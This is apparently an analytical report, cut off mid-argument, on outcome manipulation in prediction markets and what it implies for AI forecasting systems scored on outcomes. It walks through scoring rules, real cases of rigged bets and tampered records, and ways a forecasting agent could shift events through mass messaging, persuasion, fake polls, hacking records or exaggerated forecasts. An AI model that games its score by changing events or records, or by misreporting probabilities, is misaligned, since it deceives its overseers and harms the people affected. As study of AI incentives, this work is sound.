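# What outcome manipulation in betting markets implies for AI predictors scored on outcomes

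## Bets, scored forecasts and the argument from one to the other

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events, such as an interest-rate decision, an election or a storm. The standard contract, called an event contract, pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, oversees these exchanges. Its proposed rule, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), puts trading on registered venues in 2025 above $25 billion. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that the combined monthly volume of the two largest venues, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion by April 2026.

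Some people who bet on an event can also change it. A baseball pitcher can throw a ball instead of a strike, and a politician can skip a speech that people have bet on. Training an AI forecasting system can resemble betting. The system states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula calculates a reward by comparing the two. If that reward influences the system roughly as money influences a bettor, and if the system can affect the event, then the history of rigged bets is some evidence about how such systems will behave. The strength of that evidence depends on several steps in the argument, and each of them could fail.

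### How an event contract pays

*The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, a guide by the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a buyer who pays $0.75 for a contract on more than eight inches of snow falling in New York on a given day. If ten inches fall, the contract pays $1 and the buyer gains 25 cents before fees. If seven inches fall, the buyer loses the 75 cents and the person on the other side of the trade collects the dollar.

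A buyer who thinks the chance of heavy snow is *p* expects to gain *p* minus 0.75 on each contract. Anyone who thinks the chance is above 75% has a reason to buy, and anyone who thinks it is lower has a reason to sell, so people read a price of 75 cents as a probability of 75%. This reading is approximate. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) cites a study of more than 300,000 Kalshi contracts in which cheap contracts won substantially less often than their prices implied.

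### How a forecast earns a score

Now suppose someone forecasts a 75% chance of heavy snow and has no money on it. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The Brier score is the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better. Here it is 0.25² = 0.0625 if heavy snow falls and 0.75² = 0.5625 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Here it is −0.29 with heavy snow and −1.39 without, and closer to zero is better.

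The Brier and log scores differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99.9% to something that then fails to happen gets a Brier score of almost 1, where 1 is the worst possible, and a log score of −6.9. The log score would fall without limit as the forecast approached certainty. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that the log score is the cross-entropy loss of large language models with the sign reversed.

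Both rules are proper, meaning that a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best, on average, by stating its true probability. With the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to see why. Let *p* be the true probability and *q* the stated one. The expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The term (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error, and *p*(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty of the event. The forecaster's report changes only the error, which is zero when *q* equals *p*.

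### When the forecaster can move the event

All of this assumes that *p* stays fixed. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper, requiring that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event" (the principal is whoever asks for the forecast). They add that most later work on scoring rules assumes at least that the forecast does not affect the event.

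Without the assumption, the forecaster can influence the uncertainty term. This term is largest, at 0.25, when the event has a 50% chance of happening, and zero when the event is certain to happen or certain not to.

Suppose people can influence whether the 7:00 ferry leaves more than fifteen minutes late on a particular Friday, and the chance that it does is 30% if nobody interferes. A forecaster who leaves the ferry alone and reports 30% expects a Brier score of 0.21. A forecaster who can guarantee the delay and reports 100% gets a perfect score of 0, and so does one who prevents the delay and reports 0%. But someone holding a contract that pays out if the ferry is late gains only from the delay.

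A forecaster can affect an event simply by announcing a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models this by letting the event's true probability move some fraction of the way towards the announced forecast. Suppose that fraction is one fifth and that the event has a 70% chance if the forecaster announces 70%. The 70% forecast is then self-consistent, meaning that it equals the event's probability once it has been announced. By Chan's formula, however, the announcement with the best expected Brier score is about 77%, which raises the event's actual chance to 71%. That forecast is off by more than five points, yet its expected score is 0.207, against 0.210 for announcing 70% (lower is better). The gain is tiny in this case, but Chan proves that under this kind of drift no strictly proper rule makes the honest report optimal, unless the probability happens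 to be 0, 50 or 100%.

### Outcome manipulation and three things it is not

The ferry example also helps distinguish four kinds of misconduct that writers on prediction markets often conflate. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on the late departure. The contract trades at 30 cents and settles according to the harbour office's online log.

Outcome manipulation means changing the event itself. A deckhand buys contracts on lateness and then takes his time over the loading ramp.

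A trader can manipulate the price without interfering with the ferry. The trader buys until the price reaches 60 cents, hopes that others will mistake the jump for news, and sells to them at the higher price.

In settlement tampering, the ferry leaves on time and nobody manipulates the price, but a clerk changes the departure time in the log from 7:05 to 7:25.

Insider trading changes none of these things. The ship's engineer has known since Thursday night that a pump has failed, and he buys before anyone else finds out.

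Much of the reassuring research on prediction markets concerns price manipulation. Macey and Enriques call it usually self-defeating, because the manipulator buys at prices she believes to be wrong and the contract then settles at zero or one on a public fact. The model in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) predicts, however, that the effects on price can last. Neither side of that dispute helps much with the deckhand. Macey and Enriques write that the advantage of a trader like him lies "not in what she knows but in what she can do". He buys at a price that he is about to make wrong in his own favour, so he profits at settlement.

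Authors use different terms for manipulating outcomes. Macey and Enriques call what the deckhand does "action-based manipulation" and call contracts that encourage it "corruption-prone". Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov (2026), in *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation*, use "insider trading" for both changing an outcome and trading on knowledge of it.

Dai and colleagues describe the case that is hardest to classify. Polymarket sells a contract that pays if Bitcoin is higher at the end of a five-minute window than at the start, and some holders appear to trade Bitcoin itself in the last ten seconds to tip the result. Dai and colleagues call this settlement manipulation. It is outcome manipulation by trading, because the event being bet on was the price of Bitcoin and the traders changed it. The data feed reported that price correctly, and the traders were not trying to move the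 price of the contract. In the windows with the heaviest late order flow, a side to which the market had given a 90 to 100% chance lost 34% of the time when the flow ran against it, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. Dai and colleagues cannot observe intent, so they infer manipulation from the pattern of orders, reversals and profits. The other explanation they test, hedging by market makers, fits that pattern badly.

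Prices can also affect the events being bet on. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) raises the possibility that a distorted price might sway a real election, as polls sometimes do through bandwagon effects. In the harbour example, passengers could see the 60% price on their phones and turn up late, and the captain could wait for them. That trader would then have changed the event as well as the price, through the same channel as the drift in Chan's model.

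### Outcome-scored predictors

In this report, an outcome-scored predictor is an AI system whose training signal, reward or selection depends on how its forecasts compare with what happens. These predictors come in three forms, which differ in what the system could influence.

A model trained on resolved questions forecasts events whose outcomes are already known. For example, it might give the probability that a ferry was delayed on a Friday last March, and the training program checks the ferry's log. The forecast can't affect the outcome, because the ferry left months ago.

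On Thursday, a model scored on live questions makes a forecast about the ferry's Friday sailing, and it gets its score after the sailing. If the forecast stays in a database, it doesn't affect the ferry's safety. If the harbour office posts it on a screen, people who see it may react.

A forecasting agent can also browse, send messages, run code and trade. It could write to the harbour master or book forty bicycles onto the 7:00 sailing.

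One system can take all three forms in turn, since a developer may train a model on resolved questions and later give it live ones and a browser. The model would then keep what it learned in the harmless setting.

The definition's "selection" includes a developer training several models and keeping only the one with the best score. Under this kind of selection, an exaggerated forecast can be more likely to win than an honest one, even if the scoring rule is strictly proper and the forecaster can't influence the event. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives an example in which a forecaster believes that an event has an 80% chance. Given what the rivals have reported, the honest forecast wins only if the event doesn't happen, while a forecast of 100% wins whenever it does. By the forecaster's own estimate, exaggerating raises the chance of winning from 20% to 80%. A forecaster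 who exaggerates like this would also have an unusually strong reason to want the event to happen.

### The argument from precedent

Set out in steps, the argument from bettors to predictors runs as follows.

1. People whose pay depends on an outcome sometimes change the outcome.
2. Outcome-scored predictors are paid by outcomes too, in a relevant sense.
3. These predictors can affect some of the outcomes on which they earn their scores.
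4. What restrains bettors restrains these predictors less.

Someone might conclude from this that predictors scored on outcomes will sometimes change those outcomes, perhaps more readily than people do. This is an argument by analogy, so even if all its premises are true, its conclusion could be false because predictors differ from bettors in some way not on the list.

There is little doubt that people sometimes do this. Prosecutors have charged two Major League pitchers with rigging pitches for bettors, as Macey and Enriques report, and Kalshi punished a user who traded on his own candidacy, according to King & Spalding's *new trick same crime insider trading on prediction markets*. But the known cases are only the ones somebody noticed, so we can't tell from them how often people with the opportunity take it.

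The argument depends far more on the phrase "in a relevant sense". A bettor wants money before he opens an account. A training score is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model, and the model need not want it. Some bets and training scores are calculated the same way, though. In a market that runs on a market scoring rule, a trader who moves the price receives the score of the new price minus the score of the old one. An AI developer who rewards a model for beating a reference forecast uses the same subtraction to compute a baseline-relative score.

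*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) analyses such a rule when the traders decide the event. Two players trade one after the other, starting from a price of one half, and then each casts a vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes. If the first player has pushed the price above one half, her best vote is yes, whatever the other player does. If the second player is likely enough to trade, the first sets the price at a fixed point, 0.80 or 0.20 under the log rule, and the two split the profit. The price then contains almost no information about what either player knew. In one case under the quadratic rule, a 5% chance that the second player would trade was enough to cause this. The model is deliberately a worst case, in which each player controls half the outcome, and it leaves out large elections. It also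 assumes that players maximise their expected score, which is the contested part of the argument about AI. The mathematics applies to any system that behaves this way, but it doesn't show whether training produces one.

The argument assumes that the predictor can affect outcomes, and whether it can depends on which of the three forms it takes. The assumption is false for a model that is only given resolved questions. For a model that forecasts live questions, it depends on who reads the forecasts. For an agent, it is plainly true of some events. A general argument about "AI forecasters" therefore combines three arguments of quite different strength.

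As for restraint, Chan considers an audit that penalizes forecasters who misreport, but concedes that it is unclear how to penalize an algorithm. This supports the premise on punishment, but not on monitoring. A developer may be able to log every message an agent sends, whereas an exchange cannot log a ferry crew's messages.

### When manipulation pays

A single condition ties these pieces together. For someone who weighs gains against costs, manipulating an outcome pays when

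**stake × shift in probability > cost of the shift + chance of detection × penalty.**

The stake is the amount that depends on the event. For a bettor holding one-dollar contracts, the stake in dollars equals the number of contracts.

Suppose the deckhand holds 10,000 contracts on a late departure, which he bought at 30 cents each for $3,000. His stake is $10,000. Dawdling at the ramp would raise the chance of a late departure from 30% to 90%, a shift of 0.6, so the left side is $6,000. Suppose he must pay a colleague $500 to look away, and there is a 10% chance that the company finds out, in which case losing his job and winnings and paying a fine would cost him $20,000. The right side is then $500 plus $2,000, so dawdling leaves him $3,500 better off on average.

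Small changes in these numbers would stop the plan from paying. With the others fixed, it no longer pays if the chance of detection is above 27.5% or if he holds fewer than about 4,170 contracts.

That sum leaves out the 30 cents because he has already spent it by Friday. The purchase price matters if he plans the scheme from the start, and buying 10,000 contracts in a thin market pushes that price up. If he pays 50 cents on average, the whole plan earns 10,000 × (0.90 − 0.50) = $4,000 before the same $2,500 of costs, which leaves $1,500.

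A person's other interests in the event belong in the calculation as well. Ledgerwood and colleagues imagine a basketball player whose team pays him $50,000 for scoring 20 points, and who buys a contract that pays if he falls short. While the contract would pay him less than $50,000 he still does better by scoring. At exactly $50,000 he is indifferent. Above that he gains by missing, and only the excess over the bonus is his real stake. (Their example leaves out detection and penalties, which would raise the threshold.)

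Chan's audit has the same structure as the right side of the condition, a chance of detection times a penalty, except that the chance grows with the size of the misreport. Suppose the average penalty in the case above is the square of the gap between the announced and true probabilities. The best announcement then falls from 77% to 72.5%, when the true probability is 70%. Heavier penalties bring it closer to 70%, but no finite penalty makes it reach 70%. Halving the gap halves the gain but quarters the expected penalty, so some small exaggeration always benefits the forecaster. The audit also requires the auditor to have a good idea of the true probability, which is what the forecaster was supposed to provide.

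Each term in the condition has to be reinterpreted for a predictor, and the following sections take the terms in turn. "Cost of influence" covers the cost of the shift and the recorded cases. "Reach" covers the shift that a forecast causes merely by being public. "Stake" compares a position in dollars with a position in score. "Detection" and "Legal deterrence" cover the chance of discovery and the penalty. The two sections on remedies discuss whether anyone can reduce the left side beforehand, either by keeping certain questions away from a predictor or by changing how it earns its score. The condition also assumes someone like the deckhand, who does the calculation and acts on it. The section on whether training creates a motive discusses whether a trained predictor would do the same.

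## Cost of influence: what it takes to change an event by acting on it

The cost of influence is the money, labour, accomplices and access someone needs to move an event's probability by a given amount. Access means being in a position to act at all. The cost of changing the same event differs from person to person. The deckhand in the ferry example could raise the chance of a late departure from 30% to 90% for $500 because he already worked the loading ramp. A passenger who wanted the same delay would have to persuade the captain to wait, or get a crowd to turn up at 6:59, and might spend far more than $500 without succeeding.

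How hard it is to change an event also depends on its current state. If the ferry is already fourteen minutes behind, one dropped suitcase on the gangway is enough to make it late. If everyone is aboard at 6:55, delaying it takes much more. It is also easier to make a ferry late than to make it leave on time, because the crew, the engine and the passengers must all be ready for a punctual sailing, and a problem with any one of them can delay it. A bettor can pick the easier direction before buying, and a forecaster with a Brier score can pick it at any time before reporting, since a correct 0% scores as well as a correct 100%.

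### From a few seconds of talk to half a million fake streams

In the cheapest well-known case, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, held an earnings call in October 2025 while people were betting on which words he would use. He mentioned the bets and, at the end of the call, listed the words. The Roosevelt Institute, a think tank, reports in *How Prediction Markets Are Shaping Real-World Events and Eroding Public Trust* (2026) that this secured payouts for some users, but does not claim that Armstrong himself had bet. Listing the words took him a few seconds and practically no money. Anyone else would have had to get Armstrong to do it, which could have cost any amount.

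George Santos, a former congressman, bet that he would not attend the State of the Union address, according to Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*. The story treats the bet as insider trading, alongside that of a soldier who bet on the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. But Santos, like the deckhand, could decide the event he had bet on. He could guarantee a win by staying home, which required no accomplice and little effort.

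A bettor with no special position has to spend more to change an outcome. The Next Web (2026) reported that streams of "Earrings", a song by Malcolm Todd, rose by nearly 70% between June 28 and June 29, 2026, moving it from fourth to first on Spotify's US daily chart. Spotify then deleted half a million streams. Semafor's *Prediction market fraud fears grow on suspicious wagers* (2026) links the deletion to bets on Kalshi that the song would reach number one. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify slashes streams of hit song after suspicious activity*, Kalshi ran a market of about $3 million on the most-streamed song of June in the US, and it paid the winners based on the inflated figures before anyone had confirmed the fraud.

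Neither Todd nor his label seems to have been involved in the botting, according to The Fader's *Kalshi users are botting streams now* (2026). Kalshi traders have so far only been accused of running the bots, according to Consequence's *Kalshi Trader Accuses Others of Manipulating Spotify Charts With Fake Streams*. The accusation came from a rival trader, Caleb Davies, who put the odds of the song reaching the top by chance at 1 in 77 octillion.

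Benzinga's *Spotify Deleted 500,000 Fake Malcolm Todd Streams* reports that traders had put Todd's chances below 3% before the surge. At 3 cents a contract, $1,000 buys about 33,000 contracts, which pay about $33,000 if the song wins. If the fake streams turned a 3% chance into a certainty, they raised the bet's expected payout by about $32,000, or 6.5 cents per stream. Leaving out the risk of getting caught, the scheme is profitable if a fake stream costs less than that. A bigger position would justify paying more per stream, until the buying drove up the contract's price.

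The song was also already in fourth place and had been near the top for weeks. Moving a song from 400th place to first would have taken many more streams and looked even stranger.

### Changing the record instead

The song is a borderline case between outcome manipulation and settlement tampering. The bots changed the event if the contract was about Spotify's count, but they corrupted the record of it if the contract was about what people listened to. Spotify's deletion suggests that the company takes the second view. In other cases the record was plainly the target, and it was far cheaper to change than the event.

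Changing the record that settles a bet, such as by altering a map or warming a sensor, can be far easier than changing the event itself. Polymarket used a map drawn by the Institute for the Study of War, a think tank, to settle a bet on when Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad. According to the Roosevelt Institute, a member of the think tank's staff allegedly altered the map shortly before the market resolved to show the city as captured, contrary to the evidence. People had wagered more than $1.3 million, and some may have made over 33,000% by buying contracts at about a third of a cent each. In another case, in which a Polymarket trader made $21,398 on a bet of $119, French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with weather sensors.

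The people who threatened the journalist Emanuel Fabian wanted the same kind of change but had no access to make it themselves. Polymarket had settled a contract based on details in his report about a missile attack, and users who had lost money threatened him to make him alter it. He refused, and said he worried that threats or a promised share of the winnings might sway other journalists. A threat takes a few minutes, about as little money and labour as Armstrong's list of words, though it also carries the risk of prosecution. But the senders could not change the report without Fabian's consent. For someone without access, the cost of influence can be unlimited even when each attempt takes little money or effort.

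A predictor's score, too, depends on a record, such as a web page, database or news report that its developer treats as the answer. Influencing the score is therefore only as hard as changing the event or changing the record, whichever is easier.

### Buying the outcome on an open market

Moving a contract's price by trading it can be expensive, and the effect can be brief. Boise State Public Radio reports that, according to the exchange Kalshi's own study, a trader put more than a million dollars behind Spencer Pratt, a candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and moved the odds for only nine seconds. That would not help someone betting on an election, but it would be long enough if the contract settled on a price at a single instant, as Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract did. Dai and colleagues have the best measurements of what influence costs in that case.

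The model has two markets. In one, people trade an asset whose true value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the price is the best estimate of that value given the orders so far. In the other, they trade a contract that pays a dollar if the asset's closing price plus some noise is above zero. Because of the noise, the contract can still pay when the closing price is slightly below zero.

A manipulator who knows nothing about the asset buys the contract for 50 cents. One ordinary order then arrives in the asset market. There is, say, a 30% chance that it comes from someone who knows the asset's true value, and otherwise it is random. After that, the manipulator can place the last order before the close.

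If the ordinary order was a buy, the price is now 0.30, her contract is safe and she does nothing. If it was a sell, the price is −0.30 and the contract will pay nothing unless she acts, so she buys the asset. With the parameter values that Dai and colleagues use for illustration, their formulas put the price after her purchase at −0.03, which gives the contract a 37% chance of paying. She pays 27 cents more for the asset than it is worth on average, but gains 37 cents of expected payout, so she goes ahead. This is the condition from the previous section, with a stake of one dollar, a shift of 37 percentage points and no penalty.

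In the model, she also has a reason to hold back. Dealers in the asset market can't tell her order from anyone else's, but they know how often someone like her takes part, which is a reasonable assumption when a new contract opens every five minutes. The more often they expect her, the less they infer about the asset from a late purchase, and the less they raise its price in response. If she took part more than about 8% of the time, pushing after every unfavourable order would no longer be profitable. She does best at about 4%, where she makes roughly 5 cents on each 50-cent contract. Her profit comes at the expense of ordinary buyers of the contract. After an unfavourable order, someone else's late purchase of the asset might still rescue their contract, but dealers who suspect a push raise the price less in response, which lowers the contract's chance of paying out from 50% to 47%.

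A push is more often useless in a longer contract. With one ordinary order before the close, a push can decide the outcome half the time. With twenty, the same formulas give about 7%, because informed trades have usually moved the price too far from zero for a push to matter.

### What the Bitcoin trades showed

Dai and colleagues compared this with trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The five-minute contract opened on February 12, 2026, and the main data cover 16,073 of its windows up to April 8. They split each window into thirty ten-second slices and measured net orders (the imbalance between buying and selling).

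Before Polymarket launched any of these short contracts, the last slice of the window looked much like the earlier ones. Once the five-minute contract was live, net orders in the last slice were about 50% higher relative to the rest of the window. A small push is most likely to change the result when the market still has the two sides close to even just before the end. That was the case ten seconds before the end in about 6% of windows, and the final jump in those windows was about 3.9 times as large as in the others.

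About a tenth of the price move in the final ten seconds then reversed within the next ten, and about a quarter reversed in the near-even windows. There was no such reversal before the launch. A move caused by news would have lasted, so the reversal is good evidence that many of these orders carried no information about Bitcoin.

Manipulation could be profitable even though the prize is small compared with the amount of Bitcoin traded. A manipulator has to move the price only enough to change the outcome, and in the median window the price of Bitcoin moved by less than 0.07% from start to finish. People traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance in the median window.

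Dai and colleagues marked the 10% of windows with the most lopsided finish as manipulated, 1,613 in all. In those windows, the typical ten-second imbalance before the end was about $18,000, and the final one was at least 16 times as large, or around $300,000. If the traders behind it lost 0.1% buying and then reselling that much Bitcoin, the push would have cost them $300 before exchange fees. The wallets that did best in these windows made a combined $5,096 per window. The 0.1% loss rate is a guess, but it would have to be at least ten times too low for the cost to be comparable to that gain.

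There were 821 such wallets, out of about 243,000. They made $8.2 million in the marked windows and roughly broke even in all the others. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the marked windows, and professional market makers lost $0.6 million. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, puts the total transfer at $8.2 million, but Singapore Management University, where one of the researchers works, has put it at roughly $1.28 million on its website. The paper's figure is $8.22 million, which counts only the Polymarket side and leaves out fees, so the cost of the Bitcoin trades would still have to be subtracted.

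Even that number may partly reflect luck, because Dai and colleagues selected the 821 wallets by their profits, requiring at least $2,000 from at least five marked windows. Such a group will show a profit even if some of its members were only lucky, and lucky traders would also break even elsewhere. The evidence that pushes changed results doesn't depend on the wallets. When the market was near even and the push went against the side slightly ahead, the other side won 65% of the time, compared with 41% in ordinary windows. The definition of a marked window uses neither the contract's price nor its result.

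Manipulators seem to act when it costs less to move the price. Of the marked windows, 56% fell overnight, when little Bitcoin trades and a given order moves the price further, compared with 40% of ordinary windows. Weekends accounted for 44% of marked windows and 27% of ordinary ones. Some of the difference may come from the measure, since the same burst of orders stands out more in a quiet window.

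The fifteen-minute contract is a useful comparison because it settled by the same rule and was Polymarket's most heavily traded contract of this type before the five-minute one opened, so there was a lot of money to win. It settles at every third five-minute mark, so Dai and colleagues could compare those marks with the ones in between, before and after its launch. The extra imbalance in the last ten seconds was about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price and no reversal. The ten additional minutes of ordinary trading apparently made the same push much less worthwhile. Polymarket has since begun settling on an average price, and most of the pattern in the five-minute contract has disappeared.

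### Owning part of the outcome

The Bitcoin manipulator acts alone, but in many events, such as jury or board decisions, several people each decide part of the outcome. The cost of influence then includes getting accomplices. Chakraborty and Das show that a manipulator may gain an accomplice without talking to them or paying them.

In their model, where the contract pays the average of two players' votes, the first player bets on yes under the log rule until the price reaches 0.80. She doesn't push it to 0.99 because the second player trades after her and can either join in or oppose her.

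If the second player joins in, he pushes the price to 1 and votes yes. The contract pays in full, and from a starting price of 0.80 he gains −ln 0.80, or 0.22. If he turns against her, he votes no, which makes the average vote one half, and moves the price back to 0.50. From 0.80 this also gains him 0.22. At any price above 0.80 he does better by voting no. At 0.90, joining in would earn him 0.11 and voting no 0.51. So the first player stops at 0.80, which leaves him just enough room to trade that he has reason to go along. She keeps 0.47 of the total gain of 0.69, so his help costs her nearly a third of the profit.

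The result changes if the second player rarely trades, because he votes according to his own information when he stays out of the market. The first player still votes for whichever side she has bet on, but her best trade now depends on her honest estimate of his vote. Under the quadratic rule, if she thinks there is a 75% chance that he favours yes and a 96% chance that he won't trade, she sets the price at 0.86, the average vote she expects if she votes yes herself. A trader with partial control and no accomplice therefore distorts her half of the outcome, but the price remains informative.

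If a developer scored two copies of one AI model on the same event and both maximised their scores, they would fit these two roles unusually well because each could predict the other well.

### The cases nobody noticed

Macey and Enriques cite a study of Kalshi prices that covers more than 300,000 contracts. Nobody knows how many of those contracts a holder could have influenced, or how many holders tried, so nobody can calculate a rate from the known cases.

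The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Armstrong told everyone on the call what he was doing. The song case came to light because a trader who makes a living from such markets studied the streaming figures and complained. Dai and colleagues could trace individual wallets because Polymarket records every trade on a public blockchain, and they point out that centralized exchanges have no similar public record. Fabian's case is known because he spoke about it, whereas a journalist who had given in would have had good reason to keep quiet.

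Cheap manipulation is probably the most under-counted kind. Half a million fake streams show up on a chart, but a politician who skips a speech because he bet that he would looks the same as one who skips it for any other reason. If cheap cases are under-counted, the record makes successful manipulation look more expensive than it usually is.

Suspicions of manipulation can also be wrong. When Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, ended a press conference just before the payout threshold of a bet on its length, a user on X started an uproar. The Roosevelt Institute says that further investigation largely debunked the theory that she did so on purpose. The true extent of manipulation therefore lies somewhere between the proven cases and all the suspicious ones, but nobody can estimate well where.

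### The same acts for a forecasting agent

A forecasting agent saves more on labour than on any other part of influencing an event. Suppose someone wants to delay the 7:00 ferry, and one stranger in 200 would agree to hold up boarding by arguing about the fare. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one such stranger, they would have to write to about 460 people. At five minutes a message, that would take a person 38 hours. An agent could write all the messages in a few minutes, and forty copies of it could each target a different sailing.

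Running many copies of an AI helps it influence an event when any one of many people could change the outcome, but helps much less when a single person decides. When Polymarket users threatened Emanuel Fabian, for example, more messages would only have reached a man who had already refused. People can also learn to discount messages. The dealers in Dai and colleagues' model respond less to late orders once they expect manipulation, and readers who expect to hear from machines may respond less to persuasive letters from strangers.

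How persuasive an agent is matters as well as the number of people it approaches. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. That is strong evidence that an agent can get people to do small things they are free to do. But strangers often ask for donations, and the giver risks only the money, while an official who changes a decision or a clerk who alters a log risks their job. Applying the result to those requests would take further evidence, and the Fabian case shows that people do refuse.

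An agent can also invent information. Boise State Public Radio describes a 21-year-old who made up a polling company and published fake polls on several American races. News organisations reported the figures as real, and the mayor of Los Angeles shared a poll that flattered her. He said it was a social experiment, and people with direct knowledge of his Kalshi account said he had placed no bets on those races. An agent with a browser could do the same, since he used only a company name, some numbers and a way to publish them. However, Kalshi's spokesman said the markets barely reacted, and there is no evidence that the polls changed a vote.

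In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security evaluations that tested their hacking ability. An agent with that ability and the tools to use it could in principle gain access to a record like the Myrnohrad map without working for the organisation that keeps it. However, an agent set up to forecast rainfall would normally have fewer tools, and its instructions would give it no reason to attack anything.

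But an agent lacks things that the human manipulators had. It has no money unless someone gives it an account, so it can't make the Bitcoin push, which looks cheap but requires putting down $300,000 for a few seconds. It has no body, so it can't dawdle on a ramp, and it would need someone else to warm a weather sensor with a hairdryer. It also has no standing. Armstrong's words settled contracts because the contracts were about Armstrong, and newspapers print what an official tells them partly because of who is speaking. An agent can get around some of these gaps by persuading or paying people, but these accomplices can refuse or report it.

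Permissions are the most unusual item on the list because someone else sets them. A betting exchange can't take away a deckhand's physical ability to affect an event, but a developer can give a forecasting agent read-only access to the web. The agent then can't send 460 messages unless it finds a fault in the restriction. Its cost of influence therefore depends heavily on choices the developer makes before the agent sees any questions, and a figure for one agent is a poor guide to the cost for an agent with different tools.

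### An earthquake, a song chart and a central bank decision

How much these differences matter depends on the event. They don't matter for a contract on whether an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more will strike a certain region this month, because neither one bettor nor a million copies of an agent can cause one through writing or persuasion. People do cause smaller tremors by pumping fluid into rock, but that takes wells and pumps.

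Someone who can't cause an earthquake might still be able to change its recorded magnitude. Somebody has to publish that magnitude, and the first estimate may change as more data come in. If the estimate is 5.9 or 6.0, a small change to a database settles the question. Bettors would need an insider, as they allegedly had at the Institute for the Study of War, and an AI agent would need a way into the database. Such access is the only workable way to influence the outcome, and it makes a difference only in the rare month when the estimate is close to the threshold.

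The song chart is at the other extreme, since every step happens on a computer. A person who wants half a million extra streams has to rent or build a network of bots. An agent with permission to run code and open accounts might assemble one itself. The obstacle is Spotify's fraud checks, which removed the streams only after Kalshi had paid. An agent could also write thousands of posts recommending the song, without breaking into anything, and it would be hard to call any single post fraudulent. An agent's cheap labour lowers the cost of influence more here than in the other two events, though the saving is largest for a song that is already near the top.

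A central bank's decision on interest rates lies in between, and the comparison with people is less obvious. If nine members decide by majority vote, each controls a share of the outcome, like the two players in Chakraborty and Das's model, and a member who held a contract would have Armstrong's kind of access. An outsider would find it very hard to change the decision, because the members hear arguments about interest rates all day from economists, journalists and politicians, and one more well-written letter adds little. Tampering with the record would almost certainly fail too, because the result is public within minutes. If the members are split seven to two, an agent that writes better letters than a lobbyist improves its chances only slightly. At five to four it needs to change one mind, and an attempt that takes little effort and has a small chance of success might be worthwhile for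 a system that counts only its score.

An agent could do more in one position, where the bank's staff use it to prepare the forecasts that the members read before they vote. It can then affect the decision through the forecast alone.

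## Reach: when the forecast itself changes the event

A forecast's reach is how many decisions respond to it and how much each one affects the event. The influence slope measures reach as the number of percentage points the event's true probability moves for each point the forecast moves. Suppose the harbour office posts a 40% chance, instead of 30%, that the 7:00 ferry will be late, and the true chance rises from 30% to 32% because some passengers take their time. The slope is then 0.2.

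A forecast has no reach if its readers ignore it, even if there are a million of them, and very different audiences can produce the same slope. Suppose 10,000 depositors read a forecast that their bank will fail. Each extra point in the forecast leads one in 2,000 of them to withdraw their savings, and each withdrawal raises the chance of failure by 0.04 points. Each extra point therefore causes five withdrawals, which together raise the chance of failure by 0.2 points, so the slope is 0.2. Now suppose the only reader is the minister who decides whether to rescue the bank. Each extra point makes her one percentage point more likely to refuse, and a refusal makes failure 20 points more likely, so the slope is again 0.2.

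The slope can also be negative. If the harbour master reads that the ferry will probably be late and sends another worker to the ramp, a higher forecast makes a late departure less likely.

The deckhand who bet on a late ferry had to keep quiet, because the captain would have moved him off the ramp if he had told the passengers about his 10,000 contracts. A predictor that people consult can influence an event openly, just by publishing its forecast, because the people who asked for it may well act on it. This takes no accomplice or special access. If a developer gives a predictor read-only access to the web, it can't write to ferry passengers, but its forecast can still change what people do.

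### What exaggeration costs and what it earns

A forecaster who exaggerates a forecast to influence an event loses accuracy. In the condition for when manipulation is worthwhile, this lost accuracy takes the place of the deckhand's $500 bribe.

Suppose the self-consistent forecast of a late ferry is 60%, meaning that if the harbour office posts 60%, the ferry is late 60% of the time. If the office posts *q* instead and the slope is *s*, the true probability becomes

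*f* = 0.6 + *s*(*q* − 0.6).

The expected Brier score is the squared error plus the event's own uncertainty:

(*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*) = *q*² + *f*(1 − 2*q*).

With a slope of 0.2, *f* is 0.48 + 0.2*q*, and the expected score works out as

0.48 − 0.76*q* + 0.6*q*².

This is lowest where −0.76 + 1.2*q* = 0, which gives *q* = 63.3%. The event's probability is then 60.7%. The forecaster accepts an error of 2.7 points, which adds 0.0007 to the score, but the ferry becomes slightly more predictable, which subtracts 0.0014. The score improves from 0.2400 to 0.2393.

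With a slope of 0.5, *f* is 0.3 + 0.5*q*. The squared terms cancel and leave

0.3 − 0.1*q*.

Every extra point in the forecast now improves the score, so the best report is 100%. The ferry is then late 80% of the time and the expected score is 0.20, against 0.24 for posting 60%. The distortion grows slowly at first and then very quickly:

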